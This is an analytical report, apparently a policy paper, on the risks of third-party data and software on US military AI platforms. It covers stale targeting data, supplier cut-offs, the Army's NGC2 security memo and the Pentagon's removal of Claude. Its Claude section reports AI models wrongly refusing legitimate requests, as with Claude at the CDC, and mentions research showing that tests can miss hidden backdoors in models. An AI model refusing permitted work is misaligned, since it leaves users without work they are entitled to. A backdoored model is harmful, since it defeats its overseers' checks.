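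No public source ties the strike to a third-party feed. The outdated information reportedly came from a US government agency. Commercial satellite images showed the change of use years before the strike, so an outside source was more accurate than the official record. The case is still relevant to vendors because outdated information from a company can make a fused record just as stale.

Stale data matters more on a fast platform. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If 1 per cent of the records behind 1,000 targets were badly out of date, ten targets would be wrong in a day. Reviewers might not catch these errors by rechecking the same records. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that people who had outdated information and did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt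 that the area was military.

The military has been slow to learn from the strike. According to Cohen, investigators submitted a first report in April, but Central Command held on to it and let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. By early July, the DIA had not received an order for the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Later that month, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) sent a letter asking the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. An outside supplier that found an error in its own data would also need a formal procedure for reporting it.

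### Feeds that stop

In March 2025 Ukraine lost access to a satellite imagery service because the US government suspended its accounts, not because of a technical fault. Ukrainian forces had been getting commercial images through a programme run by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which buys them from companies and shares them with partners. After a public quarrel between the two countries' presidents, the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing. The imagery company Maxar confirmed on 7 March that Ukrainian accounts in the programme had been suspended, and said its other customer programmes had not changed. The United States agreed to end the pause at talks on 11 March, and access returned soon afterwards.

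The suspension lasted only days, but Ukraine could not have known that when it began. Checking Maxar's finances, code or reliability would not have predicted the suspension, because the government that held the contract made the decision.

During the 2026 war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs first delayed the release of its images of the region, then told customers in April that it would withhold them indefinitely at the US government's request. This affected customers who had no part in the war, including news organisations. The Pentagon is unlikely to cut off its own supply, so the risk is greater for allies that run an American platform on American data.

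Suppliers can also cut off services on their own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The US military lost a model supplier when Claude was removed from its systems.

A stopped feed can be hard to notice because the map may go on showing the last position it received, making a moving ship look anchored. A ship travelling at 30 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square km after one hour, and in a circle four times that area after two. Error messages may also fail to reach the right people, as the Advana audit found. As a simple precaution, the supplier can send a short signal every minute even when it has no new data. If the signals stop, the platform can warn its users and grey out the old positions.

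### Remedies and their limits

The most direct official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers the data that AI systems use in operation as well as training data, where the main worry is poisoning. The agencies recommend choosing reliable sources, tracking where data came from, and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. Their advice is not binding. They wrote it for AI systems in general, and a live military feed needs some further protections.

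**Signed data.** To sign a record, the supplier computes its hash and processes the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact record. If someone changes even one digit of a coordinate in transit, the check fails. A valid signature doesn't show that the data is true, because an AIS supplier can correctly sign a forged position that its antenna received. Signatures also don't help if an attacker has taken over the signing process, as in the LiteLLM attack.

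Signing data nearer to its source helps guard against spoofing. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo navigation satellites have offered a service that lets a receiver check that the navigation message came from a real satellite. This makes it harder to fabricate a signal, but an attacker can still record a genuine one and rebroadcast it with a delay, which can shift the position the receiver calculates.

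**Timestamps.** A record needs at least two times, one for when a sensor observed the object and one for when the data reached the platform. If the platform stores only the second, a seven-year-old image that arrived this morning looks new. With both, the operator can set a maximum age for each kind of data, perhaps minutes for a ship and months for a building. A date of last review can't replace the observation time, because reviewers looked at the Minab site repeatedly without correcting the record. A warning about old data has little effect if a commander can dismiss it without giving a reason. The operator could require a named person to record why they overrode it, although this would slow urgent strikes.

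A fused record can carry its provenance, meaning the identifiers of every report that went into it, along with each change and who made it. In the frigate example, a user could then see that two of the three sources were copies of one AIS message. If the supplier withdrew that message, the operator could find everything derived from it. This takes storage and requires every vendor to preserve the same fields, since a single connector that drops them leaves the provenance incomplete. Some users may not have permission to know a source, but a code number could show them that two reports have the same origin without naming it. Provenance covers only the links that somebody has recorded, so it would not have connected the analyst's 2019 note to the Minab target, because the two were in separate systems.

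Comparing independent sources can expose false data. For example, radar or a satellite image can contradict a forged AIS track. If two sources are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong at the same time only 0.25 per cent of the time. If one copies the other, both are wrong 5 per cent of the time. Independence is hard to establish because different products often share a hidden dependency. A drone's camera may seem independent of AIS, but the drone usually uses GPS to work out where the camera is pointing, so one spoofing transmitter could mislead both.

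For buildings, public information can serve as a second source. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking buildings against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any mismatch. That might have caught the error at Minab. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would prevent such harm, and so do not get them. By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

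The main remedy for a cut-off is a second supplier that the same event would not cut off too. Using two American imagery companies protects a customer if one goes bankrupt, but not if the US government restricts both. Ukraine had another source in ICEYE, a Finnish company which operates radar satellites. Radar works through cloud and at night, but its images look very different from photographs, so a model trained to find vehicles in one kind may do badly on the other. A platform operator would have to connect the second feed and test the models on it before the first one stopped, and pay for both in the meantime.

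## A security review of the Army's command-and-control prototype

The best public case of third-party software on a military data platform comes from the US Army. In September 2025 the authorizing official for the Army's new command-and-control system wrote that it was hosting third-party applications the Army had never assessed. The Army and the companies soon said they had dealt with most of the problems, and a year later the Army was extending the system to new units.

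### What the Army is building

The system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), combines data that the Army used to keep in separate systems for artillery, logistics, airspace and other functions. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers. The infrastructure, data and application layers resemble Maven's. The fourth layer, transport, consists of radios and satellite links, because a unit in the field often has to bring its own network.

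In July 2025 the Army awarded $99.6 million over 11 months to a team led by Anduril, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The team, which included Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, had to supply a working prototype to the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. A single battalion and its headquarters had tried an earlier version in March.

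Anduril said it had the prototype running in a field test eight weeks after the award. In a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with the new software alongside crews using the old system. Anduril said the crews using the old system struggled with delays, while those using the new software fired in seconds. The company was describing its own product, but its account explains why the Army was in a hurry.

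### The memo of 5 September 2025

The authorizing official, Gabriele Chiulli, was also chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. Breaking Defense obtained Chiulli's memo and published the story on 1 October. Reuters saw the memo too, and Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, gives the fullest account of its findings:

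- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or need for the information.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- Outside companies' applications were running on it without an Army security assessment.
- One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 flaws that somebody still had to assess.

"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not confirm that the software was secure. The memo concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access". Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo also criticised "a rush to get capabilities into the system without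 actual oversight".

Scanners raise false alarms, so the 25 high-severity flaws are more worrying than the 600 or more that nobody had yet assessed. But the backlog was also a problem. If an engineer needs half an hour to decide whether a flagged line is dangerous, checking 600 would take one person 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks of a prototype agreement that lasted 11 months.

GAO reports that the Army had rated the prototype's technical risk as low, partly because it continued earlier work. That rating is consistent with the memo because it reflected the Army's confidence that Anduril could build the system, while Chiulli was judging whether an enemy could get into it.

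The memo is strong evidence only about the state of the prototype's security on 5 September. Its author was responsible for the risk, was writing for colleagues, and had no product to sell. In their published replies, neither company denied that the findings were accurate on that date. But the public has only the passages that reporters quoted, which do not name the four applications or explain how the reviewers scanned them. The memo describes what an attacker could have done but does not report that anyone broke in.

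### Why missing access limits make a weak application more dangerous

An attacker who takes over an application can usually do whatever its user can do. On a well-run platform that may not be much, because the user's permissions limit what the application receives. If every user can see everything, a flaw in a minor tool can expose the platform's most sensitive data.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a platform hosts 20 applications, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance that an attacker takes it over in a given year. If each application can reach only its own data, an attacker can get the artillery plans only through the artillery application, so the yearly risk to those plans is 2 per cent. If any of the 20 applications opens the way to all the data, the risk becomes

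1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent.

The artillery vendor's data is now more than sixteen times as likely to leak, even though its code is as good as before, because the data's safety also depends on 19 other companies. The real prototype may have been somewhere between these two cases, because the published passages describe what users could reach, and an application's own account may have had narrower access.

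The missing logs made the open access worse. A log can show that a supply clerk's account opened 4,000 intelligence reports overnight. Without logs, a spy with a valid login or an intruder with a stolen one leaves little trace. Logging turned on later records only new events, so the later statements that the Army fixed the problems cannot establish that nobody misused the open access in the meantime.

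### The replies

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the team had already addressed the concerns as part of normal development. This is plausible, because new software changes quickly and prototypes are partly meant to reveal faults, but the memo was less than four weeks old when Breaking Defense published it. In its statement, Anduril did not list the changes or name anyone outside the team who had checked them. It also did not explain why applications were running on the system before the Army had assessed them, a complaint about procedure that a software update could not resolve.

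Palantir's reply was much narrower. A spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." The reported findings are consistent with that, since the flaws counted in the memo were in hosted applications. But the missing controls are a separate problem from flaws in code. Palantir's software can restrict access and keep security records, according to its documentation, so the team may not yet have configured these functions on the prototype, or the gap may have been in another company's part of it. The public accounts don't provide enough information to tell which. This matters because each company working on a shared platform can truthfully say that its own part works.

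The wider cloud authorization that Palantir received in February 2026 leaves the same question open. According to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward*, it covers Palantir's platforms and their underlying infrastructure, but it is not an assessment of every application that another vendor might run there.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied in a statement that the review had helped with "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and mitigating them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. He also told Reuters that the teams had fixed many issues within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had flaws.

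Garciga's account is more credible than Anduril's because it is more specific and includes an unfavourable detail. It also corrects *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), which had reported the matter as closed the day before. But to *mitigate* a flaw can mean to repair it or only to make it harder to exploit, for example by cutting the application off from sensitive data. Garciga did not say how many of the 600 or more unassessed flaws had turned out to be real. He also spoke for the organisation that had to make the system safe, so his statement is not an independent check on it.

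*US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, dev.ua's Ukrainian summary of the American reports, relays the Army's statement that an exercise went ahead "without delay" on 15 September, ten days after the memo. One application still had known flaws in early October, so the soldiers either trained without it or trained on a system that included it.

Access control appears to have taken longer than the individual repairs. Later in October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, told reporters that the service still wanted to achieve attribute-based access control, which decides each request using facts about the user and labels on the data, such as its classification. "How do we tag, and label that data," he asked, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He was speaking about Army data generally,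 so NGC2 may already have had simpler limits based on each user's job. But precise limits depend on labels, which someone has to attach to data from dozens of older systems.

### From one division to several

A second team, led by Lockheed Martin, built a parallel version for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both divisions. Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry together carry data between the cloud and units in the field, and a smaller company, Raft, supplies the tools that catalogue and convert the data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Lockheed Martin now helps install Anduril's layer and adapts applications for the Hawaii division. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that the decision falls under a ten-year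 agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion.

With a single data layer, the Army can write one set of access rules and check each application against one interface. But a serious flaw in that layer would affect every unit that uses it, whereas two separate systems would probably not have failed in the same way.

The largest trial so far took place in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers used NGC2 in the Mojave Desert for ten days. By then NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Vendors probably outnumber applications because the Army's own count of over 60 companies covers the whole system, including hardware. The applications dealt with radio communications, electronic warfare, planning, drones and unit tracking.

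Officials at the trial described much stricter controls than Chiulli had found. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control purchases, said every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational system. Rey said security teams also scan software continuously while soldiers use it. Army leaders told Axios that they had kept out vendors who could not meet the requirements, and that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning. The last claim is hard to reconcile with a memo reporting that unassessed applications were already running on the platform.

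One incident suggests that the monitoring has some effect. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, of the 4th Infantry Division, said that during recent testing the tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators worked out whether an attacker had compromised it. A year earlier, according to the memo, the Army could not see what its users were doing. But Axios does not report what the investigators concluded, and a single alarm is little evidence of how many attacks the tools would miss. To measure that, testers would have to plant a known number of malicious applications and count how many the tools caught.

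Automatic quarantine can also deprive soldiers of working applications in battle. If the tools wrongly isolated each application once in every 1,000 hours of use, and 40 applications were running, soldiers would lose one about every 25 hours, possibly the one they were using to call for artillery. Making the tools less sensitive would let more real intrusions through.

Soldiers' needs have also changed the controls. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said that an early version made troops type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors for a single login with further checks in the background. This is sensible because people who can't use a security measure tend to find a way around it. But anyone who picks up an unlocked tablet is already past the login, so security then depends on the background checks.

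A poor connection can undermine those hidden checks. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), based on four days at the trial, reports fairly frequent connection problems, equipment that overheated, and applications that did not display all the data soldiers needed. Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup. A tablet without a connection cannot check with a central service whether its user still has permission to see the data. It can block access, which leaves the soldier without the map, or use the last permissions it received, which may be out of date.

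The table compares the memo's findings with what officials have said since. The last column suggests evidence that would settle each point.

| Finding in September 2025 | Later statements | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Every user could reach all data | Rey called finer access control a goal in October 2025; Axios reported layered controls behind a single login in 2026 | A test in which users with different clearances try to open the same records |
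| No log of users' actions | Rangel said monitoring tools had caught one application behaving oddly | Logs from which an investigator can reconstruct what a test user did |
| Applications ran without an Army assessment | Welch said every application now has one before entry | The number that reviewers examined, refused and let in with known flaws |
| Four applications with known or suspected flaws | Garciga thought one still had flaws in October 2025 | A repeat scan of the same four applications |

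The system has kept growing. In September, Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the Texas-based corps was the first unit to replace its older network with NGC2. In October, Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps, whose units are spread across the Pacific. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, quotes the company as saying no single firm should control every part of the Army's system.

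Later that month the Army hired nine companies to build applications on the common layer, for a total of $93.6 million in the first year. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) lists the companies, which range from General Dynamics Mission Systems, part of a large defence contractor, to younger software firms such as Onebrief and Rune Technologies. Each will bring its own dependencies, and the Army intends to keep adding and dropping vendors, so its reviewers will always have more to assess.

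### Tests by people outside the programme

No independent body has published a test that rechecks each of the memo's findings. The closest are a series of reports by the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is part of the Army but separate from the office that buys NGC2. GAO summarises one on an exercise held in January and February 2026. The evaluators found progress in all four layers, including resilient communications, although the exercise had not stressed these to their full capacity. They listed a review of system vulnerabilities as a subject for future tests. Five months after the memo, the Army's testers had still not done this review, though the developers and the Army's security staff had presumably done their own by then.

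The Army says an exercise in May 2026 included cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats. The head of Army Cyber Command told Axios that his staff had carried out cyber defence assessments alongside the testing over the past year and passed the findings to the developers. These are probably the most relevant tests so far, but the Army has not published the results. It could publish how many attacks the testers attempted and how many the defenders noticed, without describing any of them.

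GAO is fully independent of the Army, but it audited schedules and costs and did not examine the applications for flaws. Its main finding was that the Army had no detailed plan beyond fiscal 2027 for which units would get the system, and no estimate of its lifetime cost.

The Pentagon also has its own office for testing weapons under realistic conditions, DOT&E, which reports to Congress every year. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has a chapter on the Army's older command-post software but none on NGC2. This omission means little, because the report covers the year that ended in September 2025, when the prototype was about two months old, and the next edition will be more informative.

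In the final text of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization bill, Congress included a provision to withhold half of the NGC2 money until the Army explained its plans for procurement, testing, integration and fielding, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

### Speed and prior assurance

In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, said that the biggest risk to national defence "is not moving too fast. It's not moving fast enough". In his view, the side that finds a target, processes the data and strikes first will win. If he is right, a unit that waits two years for a perfectly secure system may lose soldiers in the meantime because its old one is slow. Delay also keeps the old systems, which have flaws of their own, in service for longer.

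Ellis gave a more practical reason for scanning each piece as it arrives. If the Army had assembled the whole system first and then taken it apart for security scans, he told Axios, "It would take forever." If 40 applications each send one update a month, and each update takes a week to review, the Army would need about ten full-time reviewers to handle the 480 updates a year. That is a small team for a programme that has asked for nearly $4 billion for fiscal 2027, though the Army may struggle to find people with the right skills and clearances.

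Chiulli's warning does not really conflict with any of this. In the memo, as reported, Chiulli objected that applications were being added with no process at all and that basic controls were missing, but did not ask the Army to wait for a perfect system. Ellis's argument for early scanning supports that objection, because the Army had failed to scan the applications in the memo as each one arrived.

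Garciga's reply also weakens the case for having skipped the checks. If the teams could fix many of the problems in days or weeks, doing the work beforehand would have taken about as long, a small delay for a programme that aims to equip the whole force by 2032. The Army's best answer is that it could not have known what to fix until soldiers and reviewers had a working prototype. That is convincing for obscure flaws in application code, but much less so for access limits and logs, which any system holding classified data needs and which the team could have planned from the first day.

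How fast the Army can reasonably move also depends on what information is on the system. During a trial in Colorado, an intruder might have learned little beyond exercise plans, though one who stayed hidden could have waited for real ones. Once a corps has given up its older network, an intruder could follow actual operations, and the corps could not easily switch off NGC2 to remove the intruder. The case for moving fast is therefore strongest at the prototype stage and weakens as more units come to depend on the system.

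## The removal of Claude from US military systems

In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's Claude from every military system. Unlike the applications that the Army's reviewers objected to, Claude had been assessed, and it had passed several demanding government checks. The dispute was over what the military could use it for. Claude ran in Maven as part of Palantir's platform, so the dispute also affected a system that Anthropic neither built nor operated.

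### How Claude came to run in Maven

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the arrangement. Anthropic delivered each finished model to the Pentagon or to a *prime contractor*, the company that holds the main contract with the government, and had no further part in deploying it.

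The platform companies also accepted Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 the military version allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model picks a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon itself. Maven's ordinary targeting sequence did not obviously break the ban on autonomous warfare, since a person orders each strike.

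A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received authorization for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data, and in July the CDAO awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The court found no record of the Pentagon identifying a supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

### The dispute over permitted uses

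In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI service. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

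The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their officials, not suppliers, decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. If his account is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best practical argument, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

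On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

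The formal determination followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days. The California court dates this order to 5 March, which would put the deadline at 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling, dates it to 6 March.

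### Two statutes with similar names for the danger

Hegseth invoked two laws on the same day. The newer, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines supply chain risk as the danger that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, at any stage from design to retirement. The person's purpose must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation or the information on it.

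The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The secretary of defense | The head of a federal agency |
| Source of the danger | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Catch-all term for harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
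| Warning to the supplier | Not required in advance | Required in advance, unless the need is urgent |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review it |

As the legal publication Lawfare pointed out, § 3252 is a Defense Department procurement law and cannot support a government-wide ban. Nor does it bar defence contractors from all use of a supplier's product. The law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that, according to government lawyers, a contractor could still use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system. The restriction is therefore hard to understand as a security measure, because if Anthropic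 might sabotage its model, the model might also write sabotaged code.

### The rulings of August and September

On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, so a supplier that openly insists on a contract term does not meet the definition. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. For example, it did not discuss any less intrusive measure in its notices to Congress, and the risk assessment came from Michael's office instead of the intelligence official named in the regulations.

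Lin also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She cited Michael's "very close" email and the threat to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply the military as reasons to doubt that officials suspected it of sabotage. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

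The court in Washington took the opposite view of § 4713. In April it had refused to suspend the determination while the case continued. In the order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September a panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

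Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He relied on three facts: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

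*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, describes how the majority read the statute. In that reading, to "manipulate" can mean to operate or control something skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive, so the majority considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A supplier could therefore be a supply chain risk because of restrictions it had imposed openly and for good reasons.

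Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Drawing on the law's legislative history, she read it as a defence against "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading treats any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable as a certain danger, not just a possible one.

The wording gives each side an argument. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But a general phrase at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the items before it, and sabotage is hostile by definition. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

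The majority's reading matters well beyond AI models. A satellite company that limits how customers use its images, and can switch off their access, might now count as a supply chain risk. An agency head would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but this requirement is a weak limit if judges rarely question such findings.

The statutory rulings can both stand, because "any person" covers far more suppliers than "an adversary". The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The Washington majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions, and that it was fair to give prompt notice and then a chance to object. However, the courts were judging partly different acts, since the California case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial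 dealings.

The exclusion under § 4713 remains in force despite Anthropic's win in California. On 13 October the company asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed the California court's temporary injunction of March, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the Washington panel ruled.

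### Whether Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". A supplier can limit a model by controlling it remotely, by training it to refuse certain tasks or by restricting its use in a contract, and the evidence for each is very different.

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on a national security system, or see the military's questions. The model was a fixed file, and changing it meant training a new one, which the Pentagon would test before deciding whether to install it. A monitoring program scored the risk of each question, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the program could not block anything.

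On the public evidence, Anthropic could not shut off Claude once it was deployed. Ramasamy works for a party to the case, so his word alone would not settle the matter, but the government runs these networks with its contractors and could have contradicted him. It did not. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but he did not repeat the claim in his second statement a week later. Government lawyers then wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

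This finding applies to Claude Gov on military systems. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene during use, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the model at any time.

Built-in refusals work without any action by the supplier. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse some tasks altogether, such as helping to make chemical or nuclear weapons. A fixed model keeps the refusals it had on delivery, and nobody at a headquarters can remove them during an operation.

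The best-documented case is from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. The agency was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The Washington majority counted such refusals as evidence of risk. Lin gave the incident little weight because nothing suggested malice or even carelessness.

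For a military user, the cause of a refusal matters less than how often it happens. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 2,000. A test of 500 legitimate requests would have about a 78 per cent chance of finding no refusals, but a headquarters that sent 20,000 such requests a day would get about ten refusals daily. Evaluators can look for these failures by testing more requests on sensitive but legitimate subjects, such as reports about a chemical weapons site.

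Anthropic's two bans were only contract terms. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see whether the military was obeying them. It could have complained, gone to court or declined to supply the next model, but the installed model would have kept working in the meantime.

A contract can still leave doubt during an operation. The Pentagon cited the case of an Anthropic executive who had asked another software company about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael treated this as a challenge to a use that the contract clearly allowed. But the record does not show what worried the executive, Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The question reached the Pentagon through another company, which may have made it more alarming. When a model is supplied through another company's platform,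 the military and the model's supplier may have no agreed way to settle such a question quickly.

By the summer, the government's main argument was that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future model before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every model and controls when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Laboratory research supports a stronger argument than the one the government's lawyers made, because it shows that ordinary tests can easily miss a hidden backdoor. But that research applies to every supplier's models, including the ones that replaced Claude.

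The appeals judges raised a similar concern at the hearing in May. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, which left distrust of the company as its remaining objection.

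The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, makes a more general argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. A supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology, or attach conditions to its use, creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, it argues. This seems right as a description of dependency. It doesn't follow that the government should treat such a supplier like a saboteur, because a buyer can also reduce the risk by negotiating different terms or arranging an alternative.

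### The replacement

On 10 September Michael told reporters that the work of moving classified systems off Anthropic's models was about 90 per cent complete. "All of the Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work has been transitioned months ago," he said. He expected to finish by the end of September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The 180 days had already run out. There is no public confirmation that the rest was completed.

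Maven users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. His comments are weak evidence about quality because he gave no measurements and had written the memo that justified the exclusion. They are better evidence that the military could replace the model on its main targeting platform within months, in a year when it was also fighting a war.

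Anthropic argued in court that the long phase-out contradicted the claim of an urgent danger. The phase-out makes much more sense if the danger lay in future versions of Claude than if Anthropic might have shut Claude down in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon could keep using a model it had already tested while refusing new ones. Either way, it evidently needed Claude too much to stop using it at once.

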